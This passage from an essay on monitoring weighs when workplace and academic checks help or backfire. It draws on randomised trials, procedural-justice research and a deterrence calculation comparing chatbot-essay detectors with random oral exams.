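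Before the trial, regional managers had predicted which shops would benefit from removing the checklists. Sales rose by 5 per cent in those shops and not at all in the others. Fewer shop managers left after the checklists were removed, but more unskilled workers did, perhaps because they had found the structure useful. An average can conceal differences like these, which is a good reason not to read too much into the near-zero average effect of monitoring on performance in the meta-analyses.

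Friebel and colleagues argue that monitoring is worth having if the loss it prevents (how often problems occur, times the chance of catching them, times the loss each one causes) exceeds the time it takes plus the goodwill it destroys. A filter that stops staff from pasting client records into a public chatbot could easily pass that test, because one leak can be very expensive. Ranking staff by how many AI tokens they use prevents no obvious loss. After the trial, the bakery restored the checklist that helped shifts to coordinate and, in every shop, dropped the one that staff found demeaning.

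Who imposes the control may also matter. In Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's online experiment, workers positioned sliders on a screen, and in some rounds they had to reach a minimum score to be paid. Workers did better when a human manager had chosen to set the minimum, but not when an algorithm had. Workers with a human manager were also less likely to trust that manager with any money afterwards. A log that software collects by default may therefore cause less offence than a manager's decision to read it, though this is a guess based on a task with little in common with office work.

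### Fair procedures

Kessler and Leider kept the control itself the same but changed who decided on it and whom it bound. It backfired only when the principal imposed it on someone already known to be the agent. It worked better when a player had to choose it before knowing who would be the agent, and best when both players had to agree to it.

This agrees with research on procedural justice, the fairness of how people reach a decision rather than of the decision itself. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker began this work in the 1970s. Gerald Leventhal's 1980 list of principles includes treating people consistently and keeping the decision-maker's own interests out of the decision. Other psychologists stress "voice", the chance to state one's case. In the studies that Kessler and Leider review, people accepted an arbitrator's ruling more readily if the arbitrator was impartial and had heard them,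 and staff reacted less badly to pay cuts after a fair process. A 2001 meta-analysis by Cohen-Charash and Spector found that staff who thought procedures were fair performed better and did less deliberate damage, although a correlation can't show which came first.

Schools break these principles fairly often in misconduct cases. At Adelphi University, the same officer decided Orion Newby's case and rejected his appeal. But the cases can't show whether fair treatment makes students accept a penalty, because students who accept one seldom leave a public record. At least one student complained to the ombudsman, which found that the process had been fair.

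Having a voice also does little for a student accused on a score alone, because the student has no way to explain the score. A considerate panel may make the student feel better about the result without making it more accurate. As the psychologists would predict, a wrongly flagged student may accept a penalty because everyone was polite, but the decision is still wrong.

Perceived fairness may change how people behave when nobody is checking. In a 2002 experiment by Nagin and colleagues, a call-centre company varied how often it checked its employees' work. Some employees cheated more when checks became rarer, but many didn't. Those who cheated more tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring, according to Innovation Growth Lab's summary. Deterrence theory describes these employees well, and an employer that treats people badly may increase their number. But unhappy employees might be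 more willing to cheat for other reasons.

### Where monitoring works

Friebel and colleagues list several randomised trials in which monitoring improved performance, although their own trial found the opposite. The plagiarism checker is a useful model because it meets most of the conditions that the theories suggest for monitoring to work well. The rule against copying is clear, and mistakes are easy to correct because the student and the teacher can both open the source. The checker fails one condition, because students can still evade it easily by rewording.

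A filter for confidential data can do as well if the employer explains it. An employee who gets a warning can see at once what caused it, and loses only a minute if the software is wrong. Searching six months of prompts after a complaint has none of these advantages, even with the same software.

An appeal that costs the student little can correct many of a detector's mistakes without giving up much deterrence. Suppose that a hearing clears nine out of ten wrongly flagged students, and also a third of those who did use a chatbot. With the detector from the first example, $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and $q$ from 0.01 to 0.001. The university could restore the original deterrent by increasing the penalty by about 50 per cent, and an honest student's expected loss would still be 85 per cent lower than before. This works only if honest students can use the appeal, and if it costs six figures in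 legal fees, $q$ stays at 0.01 for almost everyone.

Random checks help most against people who evade detectors. Suppose a department picks one student in five at random for an oral exam on their essay, and the examiners catch 70 per cent of those who submitted a chatbot's work and wrongly fail 1 per cent of the others. Then $p$ is 0.14 and $q$ is 0.002. The difference is 0.138, compared with the detector's 0.89 for careless users and 0.03 for evaders. The exam works better than the detector against evaders because rewording an essay doesn't help a student explain it. People tend to regard lotteries as fair, according to the research that Kessler and Leider review.

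In Becker's model, checking even fewer students and punishing those caught more harshly saves money without weakening deterrence, because a fine twice as large at half the odds costs an offender the same on average. Polinsky and Shavell explain why this fails for people who dislike risk, which matters here because a student can't spread the risk of expulsion over many degrees. They also show that the possibility of mistakes is a further reason for lighter penalties. The 70 per cent is only an assumption, and a department would need to find out how often its examiners can tell a student who wrote an essay from one who has studied it carefully.
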